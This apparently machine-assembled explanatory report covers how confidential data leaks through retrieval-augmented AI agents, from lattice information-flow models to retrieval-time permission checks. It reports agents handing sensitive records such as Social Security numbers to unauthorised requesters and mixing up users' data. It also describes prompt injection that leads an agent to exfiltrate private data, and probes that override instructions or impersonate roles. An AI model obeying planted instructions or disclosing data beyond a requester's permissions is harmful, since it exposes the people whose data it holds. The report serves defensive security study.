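# How Confidential Information Leaks When AI Agents Retrieve Across Permission Levels

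## Retrieval agents, permission levels and the ways information crosses between them

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that searches document stores or other software tools, adds the results to its input, and then answers a question or takes an action. Organisations connect these agents to their files, mail and databases so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language.

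People who share an agent usually have permission to read different things. A payroll clerk may open salary files that an engineer may not, and a consultant may see one client's papers but not a competitor's. The agent retrieves documents for all of them, and restricted information can reach the wrong reader through it in several ways, some of which break no rule when the information is read. Researchers identified most of these ways decades before language models, in military databases that held secret and unclassified records together, and much of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

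### From a document to an answer

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the documents, cuts them into short passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software stores the embeddings in a database built to find the closest matches quickly.

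At retrieval, the system converts the user's question into an embedding in the same way, and the database returns the passages whose embeddings lie nearest to it, even if the words don't match. Microsoft gives an example for the index behind its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. When a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed".

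During generation, the software adds the retrieved passages to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for one step, including the operator's instructions and the user's request. The model writes its answer from this combined text. The software does not include a file's access list with the passage unless developers build it to do so.

An agent can also call tools. The model writes a structured request, a host program carries it out, and the result goes back into the context, where it shapes the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request by which a model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. Fetching a passage and sending an email both count, and one task may chain many such calls.

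Copilot, which companies already use, combines these pieces. When a user sends a prompt, Copilot consults the index and the organisation's data, then sends an enlarged prompt to the language model. It consults the data again before passing the model's response to the user. A single index covers text files from across the organisation's SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and a filter at query time limits each user's results to files they can already access.

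### Principals, labels and clearances

A filter of this kind has to identify the principal behind each request, which is the security term for the person, program or agent whose authority the request carries. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. The layers matter because a program calls the file store, no matter who typed the question. If the agent logs in with its own account and that account can open everything, every request passes the store's access check, regardless of the user's own permissions.

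Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. Access control expresses and enforces authorization. A valid login only authenticates an agent. Surapani and colleagues also hold that a model's choice to call a tool should never count as permission to call it, because they consider language models unreliable at judging authority.

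Governments control access to confidential data with labels and clearances. A label on a piece of data records how confidential it is or who may read it, and a clearance is the level of data that an organisation trusts a person to handle. Some data also belong to a compartment, a category that a person may enter only after formal admission, whatever their clearance. In an ordinary company, a permission level may be just the list of people who can open a file. This report writes HIGH and LOW for a more and a less restricted level, following Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues. Their 1996 *NCSC Technical Report* gathered research on databases with labels and clearances for the US National Computer Security Center (NCSC), the body responsible for the government's criteria for trusted computer systems.

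Discretionary access control lets owners decide who can access their data, as when someone shares a document with a colleague. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines it as a mechanism that lets users specify the access controls themselves, within limits. Mandatory access control applies a central rule that compares the data's label with the reader's clearance, and owners cannot waive it. Ashby and colleagues connect discretionary control with informal need-to-know, where the holder of a document judges whether a cleared colleague needs it for the job. Someone who breaches that judgement may lose their job or face a lawsuit, whereas someone who gives classified material to an uncleared person may go to prison.

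The research that Ashby and colleagues survey covered only classified material, not informal need-to-know. A company that manages access to its files through sharing links and group membership uses discretionary access control, so the classical results apply to it mostly by analogy, unless the company also labels its data and enforces the labels.

Some companies use both owner-set permissions and central rules, and either control can fail while the other holds. Early in 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set up data loss prevention policies, which are central rules that keep marked data out of certain uses. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) dates the discovery to 21 January. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that the emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts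 folders. Those users could have opened the messages themselves, so the owners' permissions were in order and the central rule failed.

### What a permission check leaves uncontrolled

A permission check determines whether a principal may open a file at that moment, but it does not control what an agent does with the contents once they are in its context. The agent can quote them, summarise them, mix them with other text, or write them into a file that more people can read. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) makes the same point about ordinary computer programs, explaining that access control and encryption do not directly enforce information-flow policies, which govern where information may go after a program has read it, including in results computed from it.

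A test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) has the same structure. A user asks an agent to read an overview document that partners may see, then a quarterly report marked internal and confidential, and then to send an outside partner a combined summary. The agent is allowed to read both documents, but sending the summary is a violation, and the text of neither document specifies who may receive it. To prevent this, a system has to track what has entered the context and label the summary accordingly. Lattice models of information flow compute this label with an operation called the join, which makes it at least as restrictive as the label of either source.

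People stored confidential information at the wrong permission level before agents did. Ashby and colleagues describe a user with a HIGH clearance who enters HIGH data while logged in at LOW. The database stores the entry as LOW and then correctly applies its access rules, so every LOW reader can see it. An agent that writes confidential meeting notes into a shared folder can make the same mistake many times a day.

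### Four kinds of leak

Ashby and colleagues explain their distinctions with a fictional firm, the Acme Technology Company, which does research and technical work for government agencies and commercial clients. Acme labels its clients LOW, and its projects LOW unless they use certain critical technologies, which makes them HIGH. The link between a project and the client who pays for it is HIGH. An employee with a LOW clearance may therefore read about LOW projects and see the client list, but may not learn which client sponsors which project. A database designer would normally store the client's identifier in the project's record, but Acme's designer puts the links in a separate table and labels the whole table HIGH.

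Direct disclosure occurs when the system shows someone restricted data itself, which they have no right to see. At Acme, this would happen if a LOW employee's search returned a row of the link table, or if an agent that had read the table named the sponsor in its answer to that employee.

Inference means working out a restricted fact from permitted ones, often with less than full certainty. Suppose a LOW project record describes a heat shield for a reusable space capsule, and only one company on the LOW client list flies capsules. An employee can link the project to that client without opening anything forbidden, and could do so even if Acme deleted the link table or had never made one. Ashby and colleagues stress that all the data behind an inference are at LOW and that nobody at HIGH needs to help. They also say that a system with the government's highest security rating prevents inference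 no better than one with a lower rating, because the weakness lies in what the data mean and how the owner labelled them.

A retrieval-augmented agent can make inferences that users would otherwise have to make themselves. In 1996 Ashby and colleagues listed artificial intelligence as a neighbouring field that aims to infer new facts from known ones, while database security tries to prevent some of the same inferences. An agent with both LOW documents in its context may name the capsule company in answer to a plain question about the project, even if the person asking never thought to combine the documents.

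Aggregation occurs when a collection deserves a higher label than any of its parts. It has two forms. In a data association, the link between two facts is more sensitive than either fact, such as the link between Acme's projects and clients or between an employee's name and salary. In cardinal aggregation, many records of one kind are more sensitive together than individually. For example, any single Acme employee's degree and major are unclassified, but those of the whole staff carry a higher label because the pattern of expertise could identify the critical technologies.

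Ashby and colleagues treat inference as a weakness, but aggregation as a kind of labelling rule that an owner adopts, often to limit inference. If an owner labels the project–client link HIGH, exposing that link becomes direct disclosure, which a system can block by guarding one table. An owner who labels the collected education records has a harder task, because someone must decide how many records make a collection.

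A covert channel is a path not designed for communication that a process with access to HIGH data uses to signal to a process without it. In the textbook example, a program at HIGH fills and empties a shared disk in a pattern that a program at LOW can observe and decode. A covert channel requires the HIGH data to be present and an active sender at HIGH, while inference requires neither. A side channel also carries information outside the intended output, but unintentionally, as when an observer learns something from how long a reply takes.

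### Who or what causes a leak

Ashby and colleagues named insiders, authorised users entitled to only some of the data, as the main threat to databases in 1996, followed by malicious code. With retrieval agents, insiders remain a threat, outsiders have a new way in, and information also leaks without anyone intending it.

The insider may just be curious, or may not be looking for confidential information at all. The joke in John's title comes from a sketch posted online on 1 December 2026, in which a fictional employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Microsoft states that Copilot shows users only data they have permission to view. John explains that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed in years. Finding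 such files used to take hours of searching, which protected them. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security firm Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no count, and his firm sells protection against the problem, but the mechanism he describes does not require a flaw in the agent.

Other insiders ask for things that are plainly not theirs. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave an agent access to an invented owner's emails, which contained sensitive details, and had someone else without that access ask for them. The agent handed over the messages with a Social Security number and a bank account number unredacted. An attacker's prior knowledge also matters. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) sorts attackers by their access to the model's internals and their prior knowledge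 of its training data or the stored documents. An employee typically has no access to the internals but a good deal of prior knowledge, which makes it easier to infer confidential information.

An outsider without an account can attack by getting text in front of the agent. Surapani and colleagues list emails, web pages, documents and support tickets among the things an attacker can control and an agent may fetch. If the model treats a sentence in one of them as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, the agent may search for private data with the permissions of the employee it serves and send the results out through another tool. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds attackers who send a series of probing questions to infer what the store contains, without planting any text.

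An agent can also cause a leak with no attacker present. In another case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a constructed test, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. The human resources department has temporarily left a staffing document with pay guidance there, under a harmless title, and the agent shares it with the rest. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an actual incident at Meta, in which an employee followed an agent's flawed technical advice and exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. The agent had not retrieved the data for anyone.

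Consumer agents raise the same worry. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), based on internal posts by Meta staff, describes the company's Muse agent sending people messages that seemed meant for others. One employee, who used it for fishing weather, received two bank balances that were not his. It is unclear from the posts whether the balances belonged to anyone. Muse may have mixed up accounts or invented the balances, as other posts report it did with information about purchases.

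*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) calls this kind of mix-up information leakage across contexts, which it defines as information from one context appearing in another whose permissions do not cover it. Its example is a customer service agent that loads one customer's balance and later mentions it to the next customer. Tests that clear the agent's context between tasks cannot catch this, because clearing the context removes the information that would leak.

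## The lattice model and what it guarantees

An agent that has read several documents needs a rule for labelling whatever it writes from them. The usual rule comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model covers where information may go after a program has read it, which a permission check does not. Designers of secure agents still build on her work. For example, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of labels and combines them in the same way.

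### Objects, processes and security classes

The model has five components. Objects hold information and can be as large as a file or as small as a program variable. Users count as objects too, because they can receive information. Processes are running programs, and they cause every flow of information. Each object belongs to a security class, which is Denning's name for a label. A label can stay fixed, as a user's clearance normally does, or change with the object's contents. A changing label suits the context of a retrieval-augmented agent, because the context's contents change with every document the agent fetches.

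The class-combining operator, written ⊕, takes two classes and gives the class of any result computed from both. This class is the same whatever the computation, so the sum and product of the same two numbers get the same label. The flow relation, written →, defines which flows are permitted, with A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B. In Denning's definition, information flows from A to B whenever information associated with A affects the value of information associated with B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

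### Why the classes form a lattice

Denning derived the structure of the classes by requiring consistency. If permitted operations can produce a flow indirectly, the flow relation must also permit that flow directly. For example, the program `b := a; c := b` copies the value of `a` into `b`, then the value of `b` into `c`. If both steps are secure, `c := a` must be secure too, because otherwise a programmer could get around a ban on copying `a` to `c` by copying through `b`. The relation is therefore transitive, meaning that if A → B and B → C, then A → C.

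Every class must be able to flow to itself, since the statement `a := a` is harmless. If two classes may each flow into the other, one is redundant and the designer can drop it. These conditions make the classes a partial order, in which some classes can rank above others and some pairs can have no ranking.

Two more programs settle what ⊕ must do. Suppose a system allowed `c := a + b` but forbade `c := a`. A programmer could run the addition with `b` equal to zero, and `c` would receive `a` anyway. So each operand must be able to flow into the class of the result. Now suppose that `a` and `b` may each flow separately into the class of `c`, and that `c1` and `c2` have the same class as `c`. The program

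`c1 := a; c2 := b; c := c1 * c2`

uses only permitted steps and leaves `c` with information from both sources. The combined class must therefore be able to flow into the class of `c`. It follows that A ⊕ B lies at or above both A and B, and at or below every other class that does. This is the join.

Denning also assumes that the number of classes is finite and that there is a lowest class for public information, such as the constants in a program. From all the assumptions, she derives a highest class and a second operator, the greatest lower bound, which gives the highest class whose information may flow to all of several destinations. An ordered set with both operators is a lattice.

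Some sensible policies do not start out as lattices. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of isolated classes, where no information may pass from one class to another. If the classes are a firm's departments, nobody can combine a sales document with a legal one, because no label exists for the result. Adding a public class below the departments and a top class above them makes the policy a lattice, and the combined document gets the top label.

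Denning, Denning and Graham (1976) prove in *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* that any policy with finitely many classes can become a lattice without changing which of the original flows are legal, provided its flow relation is transitive and lets each class flow to itself. The method replaces each class with the set of all classes that may flow into it, orders these sets by inclusion, and adds sets wherever a join is missing. In their ten-class example, three classes that could all flow into one another merge into one, and the lattice needs only four extra sets. A company that created its access groups without a plan can therefore still use the model if its rules about onward sharing are transitive.

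### Computing the label of a result

The central rule covers any value computed from several inputs. A value f(a₁, …, aₙ) may flow to an object b only if

label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

If b has a fixed label, the system blocks the flow when this condition fails. If b's label can change, the system raises it until the condition holds. Because ⊕ is a join, checking the combined label is equivalent to checking every input separately. The software in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) is simpler because of this equivalence, since it keeps one running label instead of a list of sources. An agent can also keep one running label for its context.

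With ranked levels such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, the join is just the higher of the two. Categories are less simple. Denning considers a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records on individuals. A label is a set of these categories, which gives eight possible labels, from the empty set to all three. Information may flow only to an object whose label includes every category in its own label, and the join of two labels is their union. Suppose a program uses someone's medical record and bank statements to write a report. The report's label is

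{medical} ⊕ {financial} = {medical, financial}.

The program may save the report in a file with that label or in one that carries all three categories, but not in a file labelled {medical}, because people cleared only for medical records would then learn about the person's finances.

Many organisations have no categories and simply keep a list of people who may read each file. Kolluri and colleagues treat such a list as a label, and its join is the intersection of the lists. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen may read a budget, while Ben, Chen and Dara may read a staffing plan. A summary of both has the label

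{Ana, Ben, Chen} ⊕ {Ben, Chen, Dara} = {Ben, Chen}.

An agent may send the summary to Ben or Chen, but not to Ana, who has no right to see the staffing plan, or to Dara, who has no right to see the budget. The label {Ben} would also protect both documents, but it would exclude Chen for no reason. Removing names from a list makes it more restrictive, so the list that names everyone is at the bottom of this lattice and the empty list is at the top.

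Organisations can combine levels with categories. In Sandhu's notation, the join of ⟨top secret, {A}⟩ and ⟨secret, {B}⟩ is ⟨top secret, {A, B}⟩. The number of possible labels doubles with each new category, although few are used. Sandhu cites a lattice, based on common military practice, in which four levels and eight categories give 1,024 possible labels. The military used 21 of them.

The join protects a result only as well as the labels on its inputs. Combining two LOW documents gives a LOW result, so the join does not stop a reader or an agent from deducing a HIGH fact from them.

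### No read up, no write down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published a model of military security in 1973. Sandhu reduces it to two rules for running programs, where each program has a label, as each file does. A program may read a file only if the program's label is at or above the file's ("no read up"). It may write to a file only if the file's label is at or above the program's ("no write down"). The program must also satisfy the permissions that owners set.

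Sandhu explains why the second rule is needed with an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a file named PRIVATE. Owner-set permissions do not stop Dick from copying the contents into a new file, which Dick owns and can open to Harry. The leak can happen even if Dick is loyal. Harry can give him a good text editor that secretly makes the copy and grants Harry access to it. Security researchers call such a program a Trojan horse.

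Suppose Tom and Dick have secret clearances, Harry has none, and Tom has labelled PRIVATE as secret. When Dick runs the editor at the secret level, it can read PRIVATE, but any copy it makes must be secret or higher, and Harry cannot open it. When Dick runs the editor at the unclassified level, it cannot read PRIVATE. If Harry also had a secret clearance, the rules would not stop him from getting the information, because it would stay at the secret level.

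Like Dick's editor, a retrieval-augmented agent that obeys an instruction planted in a document uses one person's permissions to do what another person wants.

The write rule applies to programs but not to people. An organisation trusts someone with a secret clearance to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo, but it does not trust their software, which may contain a Trojan horse. The person therefore has to log in at the unclassified level to write the memo. By this reasoning an agent counts as software, even if its output resembles a colleague's.

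Denning shows why the two rules are enough to enforce a lattice policy. If a program with label p can read `a` only when label(a) → p, and can write `b` only when p → label(b), then transitivity guarantees label(a) → label(b) for every file `a` it reads and every file `b` it writes. Enforcing the rules requires no knowledge of what the program does. But as Denning and Denning point out, every input must then be allowed to flow into every output, even if some outputs depend on only a few of the inputs.

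The write rule was also easy to get wrong. Denning noticed that ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system with security labels, was described in print as letting a process with top secret clearance write to an existing file with a lower label. Such a process could copy a top secret file into an unclassified one.

The two rules also do not specify who may change a label. A system that relabelled a secret file as unclassified and then let Harry read it would obey both rules at every moment. Some defenders of the Bell-LaPadula model replied that it tacitly forbids label changes, a condition known as tranquility. McLean (1987) rejected this defence because the model's own rules for the Multics operating system include one that breaks tranquility, and because a model that never allowed label changes would be too restrictive.

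Even raising a file's label can leak information. Sandhu considers a program that upgrades an unclassified file to secret. This leaks no secrets if the program is unclassified, but if the program is secret, a Trojan horse can use the file's disappearance from unclassified users' view as a signal.

### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow occurs when a program copies a value, or something computed from it, into another object. Denning's model also covers implicit flows, which come from a program's choice of whether to do something. Her example is the statement

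`if a = 0 then b := 0`.

Let `a` be HIGH and `b` be LOW, and let `b` start at 1. Anyone who reads `b` afterwards learns whether `a` was 0, because `b` is 0 if it was and still 1 if it wasn't. When `b` is still 1, the program never carried out the assignment and moved no data, yet the reader learns that `a` was not 0.

Agents can cause implicit flows through their actions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of planned redundancies and then books an exit interview for one employee. The agent has copied no text from the list, but people who can see the calendar learn that the employee is on the list.

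To control implicit flows, Denning requires the label of the condition to be able to flow to every object that the branches of the program might change. A monitor that follows labels only while the program runs can miss this. She shows the gap with a program that J. S. Fenton, a researcher at Cambridge, had devised:

`b := false; c := false`
`if not a then c := true`
`if not c then b := true`

Suppose `a` is HIGH, the other two variables start as LOW, and the monitor raises a variable's label only when an assignment takes place.

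| Value of `a` (HIGH) | `c` after the second line | `b` after the third line |
|---|---|---|
| true | false, labelled LOW | true, labelled LOW |
| false | true, labelled HIGH | false, labelled LOW |

In both cases `b` ends up equal to `a` and keeps the label LOW. The information leaks through the assignment that did not run. Denning's remedy is for the compiler to examine both branches beforehand and add an instruction that raises the label of `c` whether or not the assignment runs. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that such leaks are generally hard to catch because confidentiality depends on all the ways a program could run, and a monitor observes only one.

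Denning and Denning went further and checked whole programs before anyone ran them. A perfect check is impossible. To judge the statement "if f(x) halts then y := 0" exactly, a checker would have to decide whether an arbitrary computation ever stops, and no algorithm can do that for every case. Their checker therefore looks for any forbidden flow written into the program, even in a part that can never run. As a result it rejects the following program, which is perfectly safe, because `x` cannot be both zero and not zero:

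`if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`.

They also found leaks in error handling. In one example, a program repeatedly adds a confidential number to a running total and writes the count of additions to a public file. Eventually the total becomes too large for the machine to store, and the program stops. A reader can then get a good estimate of the confidential number by dividing the largest number the machine can store by the last count. They propose disabling such interruptions unless the programmer writes code to handle them, because the checker can then examine that code too.

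A language model makes an agent's choices, and a compiler can't analyze the model's branches as it can an ordinary program's. Label tracking in agents therefore usually starts by cautiously assuming that every output depends on everything in the context.

### Noninterference

Bell and LaPadula's rules govern reading and writing as a means to a security goal. Goguen and Meseguer defined that goal in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Their condition, noninterference, requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see.

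They describe a computer system as a machine that is always in some state. Users issue commands, each command may change the state, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let w′ be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible w,

output(w, u) = output(w′, u).

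This means u sees exactly what they would have seen if the members of G had never used the system. For levels of secrecy, Goguen and Meseguer require that users at or above any given level not interfere with users at any lower level. Information may still flow upward, so HIGH users may read what LOW users write.

The definition is strict enough to cover whether a file exists. Suppose a file did not exist at the start, and a group's commands to create, change or delete it do not interfere with u. Then the system must always report to u that the file doesn't exist, whatever the group has done since.

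According to Sabelfeld and Myers, the usual way to prove the property for programs is to show that an attacker cannot distinguish two runs that differ only in confidential input. For a retrieval-augmented agent, this would mean taking two copies of the system that are identical except for the salary figures in a HIGH file, and asking both the same question as a LOW employee. Everything the employee can observe has to match. A hint, a changed order of search results, or a refusal that appears in only one copy would each break this condition. For models that pick their words partly at random, as many do, the comparison would have to cover the probability of each answer. Sabelfeld and Myers list shifts in probability among the ways a system can leak, and an attacker who can repeat a question many times is well placed to detect them.

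Noninterference is a strong guarantee because it holds regardless of the method of attack, including Trojan horses, implicit flows, and users who collude to get around the rules. But it rests on several assumptions.

The first is that the model of the system is complete. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains all the information the system gives its users, and they remark that users can presumably also learn things outside the system. If the model leaves out response times, a proof does not cover leaks through them. Likewise, a monitor that enforces the policy in a running system has to check every flow. If an agent has a tool that bypasses the monitor, the proof does not apply to that tool.

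The labels must also be right. A proof starts from a given assignment of users and data to levels, so it cannot show that someone has stored HIGH data at LOW.

Finally, the policy has to name what must stay secret. Goguen and Meseguer do not cover the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, or how a system verifies who its users are. They describe four stages of work: finding out what security a community needs, writing it as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They consider only the last stage purely mathematical. They also say that a separate check is needed to show that a proof about the design holds for the actual code.

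SRI credits noninterference with great success as a formal basis for military multilevel security, but most ordinary software cannot meet it in full. *Information-flow Security*, a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a password check, which compares what a user typed with a stored secret and gives a reply that depends on that secret. Sending an encrypted message over a public line also breaks the condition, because the encrypted text depends on the confidential message.

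### Label creep and declassification

A system that labels results with the join can only move labels up the lattice, toward fewer readers. Suppose an agent working for Chen reads the budget and the staffing plan, and the label of its context becomes {Ben, Chen}. It then opens a contract that only Chen and Dara may read, and the label shrinks to {Chen}. If Chen now asks the agent to email Ben the date of the budget meeting, the system blocks the message, even though the date appeared in a document Ben can open.

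This is label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers consider it the reason systems that track labels at run time have been too restrictive for general use. Kolluri and colleagues find that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive in the same way. This happens because the system cannot determine which sources a given sentence used, so it has to treat the sentence as if it used all of them. The join is not at fault, since it is the least restrictive label that protects all the sources.

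Declassification, the deliberate and authorised lowering of a label, does not fit inside a lattice, as Sandhu explains. An organisation may want HIGH information to reach LOW readers only after a sanitising program has removed the sensitive parts. HIGH may then flow to the sanitiser and the sanitiser to LOW, but HIGH may not flow directly to LOW. The flow relation is therefore not transitive, and a lattice requires it to be. Systems usually treat such cases as exceptions.

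*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) made declassification part of the labels. Each label names the data's owners and the readers each owner allows. Only people on every owner's list may read the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the new label keeps all the owners from both. If an owner appears in both labels, the new label keeps only the readers on both of that owner's lists. Owners can loosen their own part of a label but nobody else's, so no central office has to approve releases.

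They illustrate this with a medical study. A patient owns her medical history and allows herself and the hospital to read it. The study then lowers labels in four places:

1. An extraction program, which has authority to act for the patient, removes her name and other identifying details. It replaces her label with one that the researchers own.
2. The researchers add the makers of a statistics package to their list of readers. The package can now use the data, but it cannot pass the data on, because its makers are not the owners.
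3. The package combines the data with its makers' private database, so the result has two owners, and only the makers appear on both lists. The makers release their part so that the researchers can read the result.
4. The researchers publish the findings by removing the label altogether.

The patient has to trust the extraction program and the researchers, but not the statistics package. Before the last step, publication, someone also has to judge whether the results are safe to release, because labels can't be used to decide this. Myers and Liskov consider publication acceptable as long as the study has so many patients that nobody can extract information about any one of them from the results.

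Declassification weakens the guarantee that HIGH information never affects LOW users. The system guarantees only that the information reaches them through approved points of release, so the protection is only as good as the decisions made there. Goguen and Meseguer anticipated this with policies that can state that one group may affect another only through a particular set of commands, and that do not assume flows are transitive. They criticised the common practice of exempting "trusted processes" from the rules, and wanted designers to write down exactly what each such program may do. A 1992 SRI report extended the definition of noninterference to these policies, and Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, considers the extended definition the accepted one.

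Agents make it harder to decide who should approve a release. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask its user to lower the confidentiality label on a piece of data, but they chose to have the user approve individual actions because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. If Chen approves one email to Ben, the rest of the context keeps its label.

### What the model leaves out

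Denning said her model did not cover covert channels, such as a process's effect on system load. Denning and Denning took three categories of channel from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Legitimate channels are a program's declared outputs, storage channels are other places where it can leave data, and covert channels carry information without stored values, through effects such as running time, power consumption, noise and electromagnetic radiation. The Dennings' checker handles legitimate and storage channels, and they leave covert channels to other mechanisms.

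Sandhu gives an example that works like the shared disk, but with memory. A Trojan horse at the secret level fills most of a computer's memory or frees it, and an unclassified program detects which by requesting a large block and checking whether the request succeeds. Other programs' memory use causes errors, but standard coding techniques can correct them. Without countermeasures, such channels could carry several million bits per second in 1993. They are hard to find, and closing them usually slows the machine down.

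Enforcement can itself leak information. Denning describes a program that holds a confidential number and deliberately attempts that many forbidden operations. The system blocks them all, but the program's owner then learns the number from the log of blocked attempts. An agent's refusals could leak information in the same way if other people can see them.

By 1975 Fenton, and separately Anita Jones and Richard Lipton, had shown how to keep an isolated program's running time from depending on confidential data. But Denning and Denning also report that Steven Lipner, a security researcher, concluded that closing timing channels is difficult at best and may be impossible when programs share a machine. Myers and Liskov, like Denning two decades earlier, left timing out of their model.

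Sabelfeld and Myers concluded that a confidentiality claim makes sense only relative to what an attacker can observe. A smart card draws its power from the terminal that reads it, so a hostile terminal can measure the card's power use, which someone attacking a distant server usually cannot do. Users of a retrieval-augmented agent can observe at least its answers, its actions, and its response times.

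## Checking permissions at the moment of retrieval

An agent cannot quote a passage that never enters its context, so designers usually check permissions while the agent searches. A working check stops direct disclosure, but restricted data may still affect which permitted results the search returns. Database researchers studied this problem in the 1980s, and their solution gives a standard for judging the checks in today's retrieval systems.

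### Answers that match an authorised view

Database software in the 1980s was too large for anyone to verify, so researchers proposed putting a trusted filter between the database and its users. The filter removed whatever the user had no clearance to read. Suppose a table lists employees' names, which are LOW, and their salaries, which are HIGH. A LOW user asks for the names of everyone who earns more than 100,000. The database compares the salaries and returns a list of names, which the filter lets through because it contains only LOW data. The user learns who earns more than 100,000.

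In 1985 Denning solved this with a commutative filter. It makes the answer equal to the one the user would get by querying an authorised view, which is the database without anything that user may not read. If D is the database, q the query and F the removal of restricted data, the condition is

F(q(D)) = q(F(D)).

In the salary example, the right-hand side yields no names because the authorised view has no salaries to compare, so the system must return no names either. It does not have to build a separate view for every user. The database can still select rows and columns, handle subqueries and choose an efficient order of work, as long as the result is the same.

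A system that meets this condition also has noninterference for the content of its answers, because changing a HIGH salary cannot change anything computed from F(D). But Denning said the technique does not stop a Trojan horse from leaking data. Su and Ozsoyoglu found that the rules that keep a database consistent can also reveal restricted data. If a company sets salaries by rank, someone may deduce the salaries just from the ranks they are allowed to read.

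Agents can answer the same kind of conditional question. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager, Alice, who may see her own salary and that of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks an agent to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. Alice may read either figure, but which one she receives tells her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000.

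Karthikeyan and colleagues use a program outside the model to encrypt each computed result so that only people allowed to read all of its inputs can decrypt it. This is the intersection rule for lists of readers. Alice cannot read the result because it depends on Charlie's salary, which she is not allowed to see. The rule also blocks harmless statistics, such as an average across a whole sector, so they let approved tools attach looser policies to particular calculations. This is a kind of declassification, and someone has to judge in advance which calculations are safe.

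### Why similarity search needs a separate check

An embedding contains no reliable record of who may read a passage. If an engineer asks about executive pay, the closest passages are the ones about executive pay, whoever owns them. Keyword search has the same limitation. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the set of documents that a secure search should return as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

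where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the policy that permits or denies user u access to document d. A similarity search computes only the part about relevance.

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested permission checks with three invented tenants, which are customers or departments that share a system but should see only their own data. Finance, engineering and legal each had 100 documents in a shared store. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked about another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one unauthorised passage, and with a check, none did.

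The probes deliberately asked for other tenants' data, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary questions cause leaks. For items that agents remember between conversations, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports that search without a permission check put forbidden items into 82,266 of 100,000 contexts. When the system checked authorisation before ranking, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item.

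A permission check outside the model also withstands prompt injection aimed at the search. Arceo and Narsing sent 90 probes that used tactics such as overriding the agent's instructions or impersonating another role. Without the check, between 62% and 80% of the probes retrieved another tenant's data. None did when the check was in place, because the wording of a request cannot change the database's policy. This result depends on the login system assigning each user to the right tenant and on every document having the right owner. The experiment did not cover timing attacks or an insider who controls the server.

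### Attaching permissions at ingestion

Designers can first control access at ingestion, when software indexes the documents. Arceo and Narsing's system tags each document with its tenant, and every passage cut from the document inherits the tag. Designers can also build a separate index for each access policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes a newer approach that transforms the embeddings differently for each policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. Restricting matches this way does not guarantee that the embeddings hide the underlying text.

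During indexing, the software reads every document, although users and the answering model see nothing. If it attaches the wrong permission tag, every later check will enforce the wrong rule. A correct tag can also become outdated. When a manager removes someone from a folder, the change takes effect in the file store, but the index may keep the old access list until its next update. Until then, that person can't open the folder's files but can still get their contents through the agent.

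### Filtering before or during the search

To filter before the search, the system looks up the user's groups and adds them to the query as a filter. The search then ranks only the passages that match the filter. If it compares the query with every permitted passage, it computes q(F(D)) directly and meets Denning's condition. Neither the model nor the user receives restricted text.

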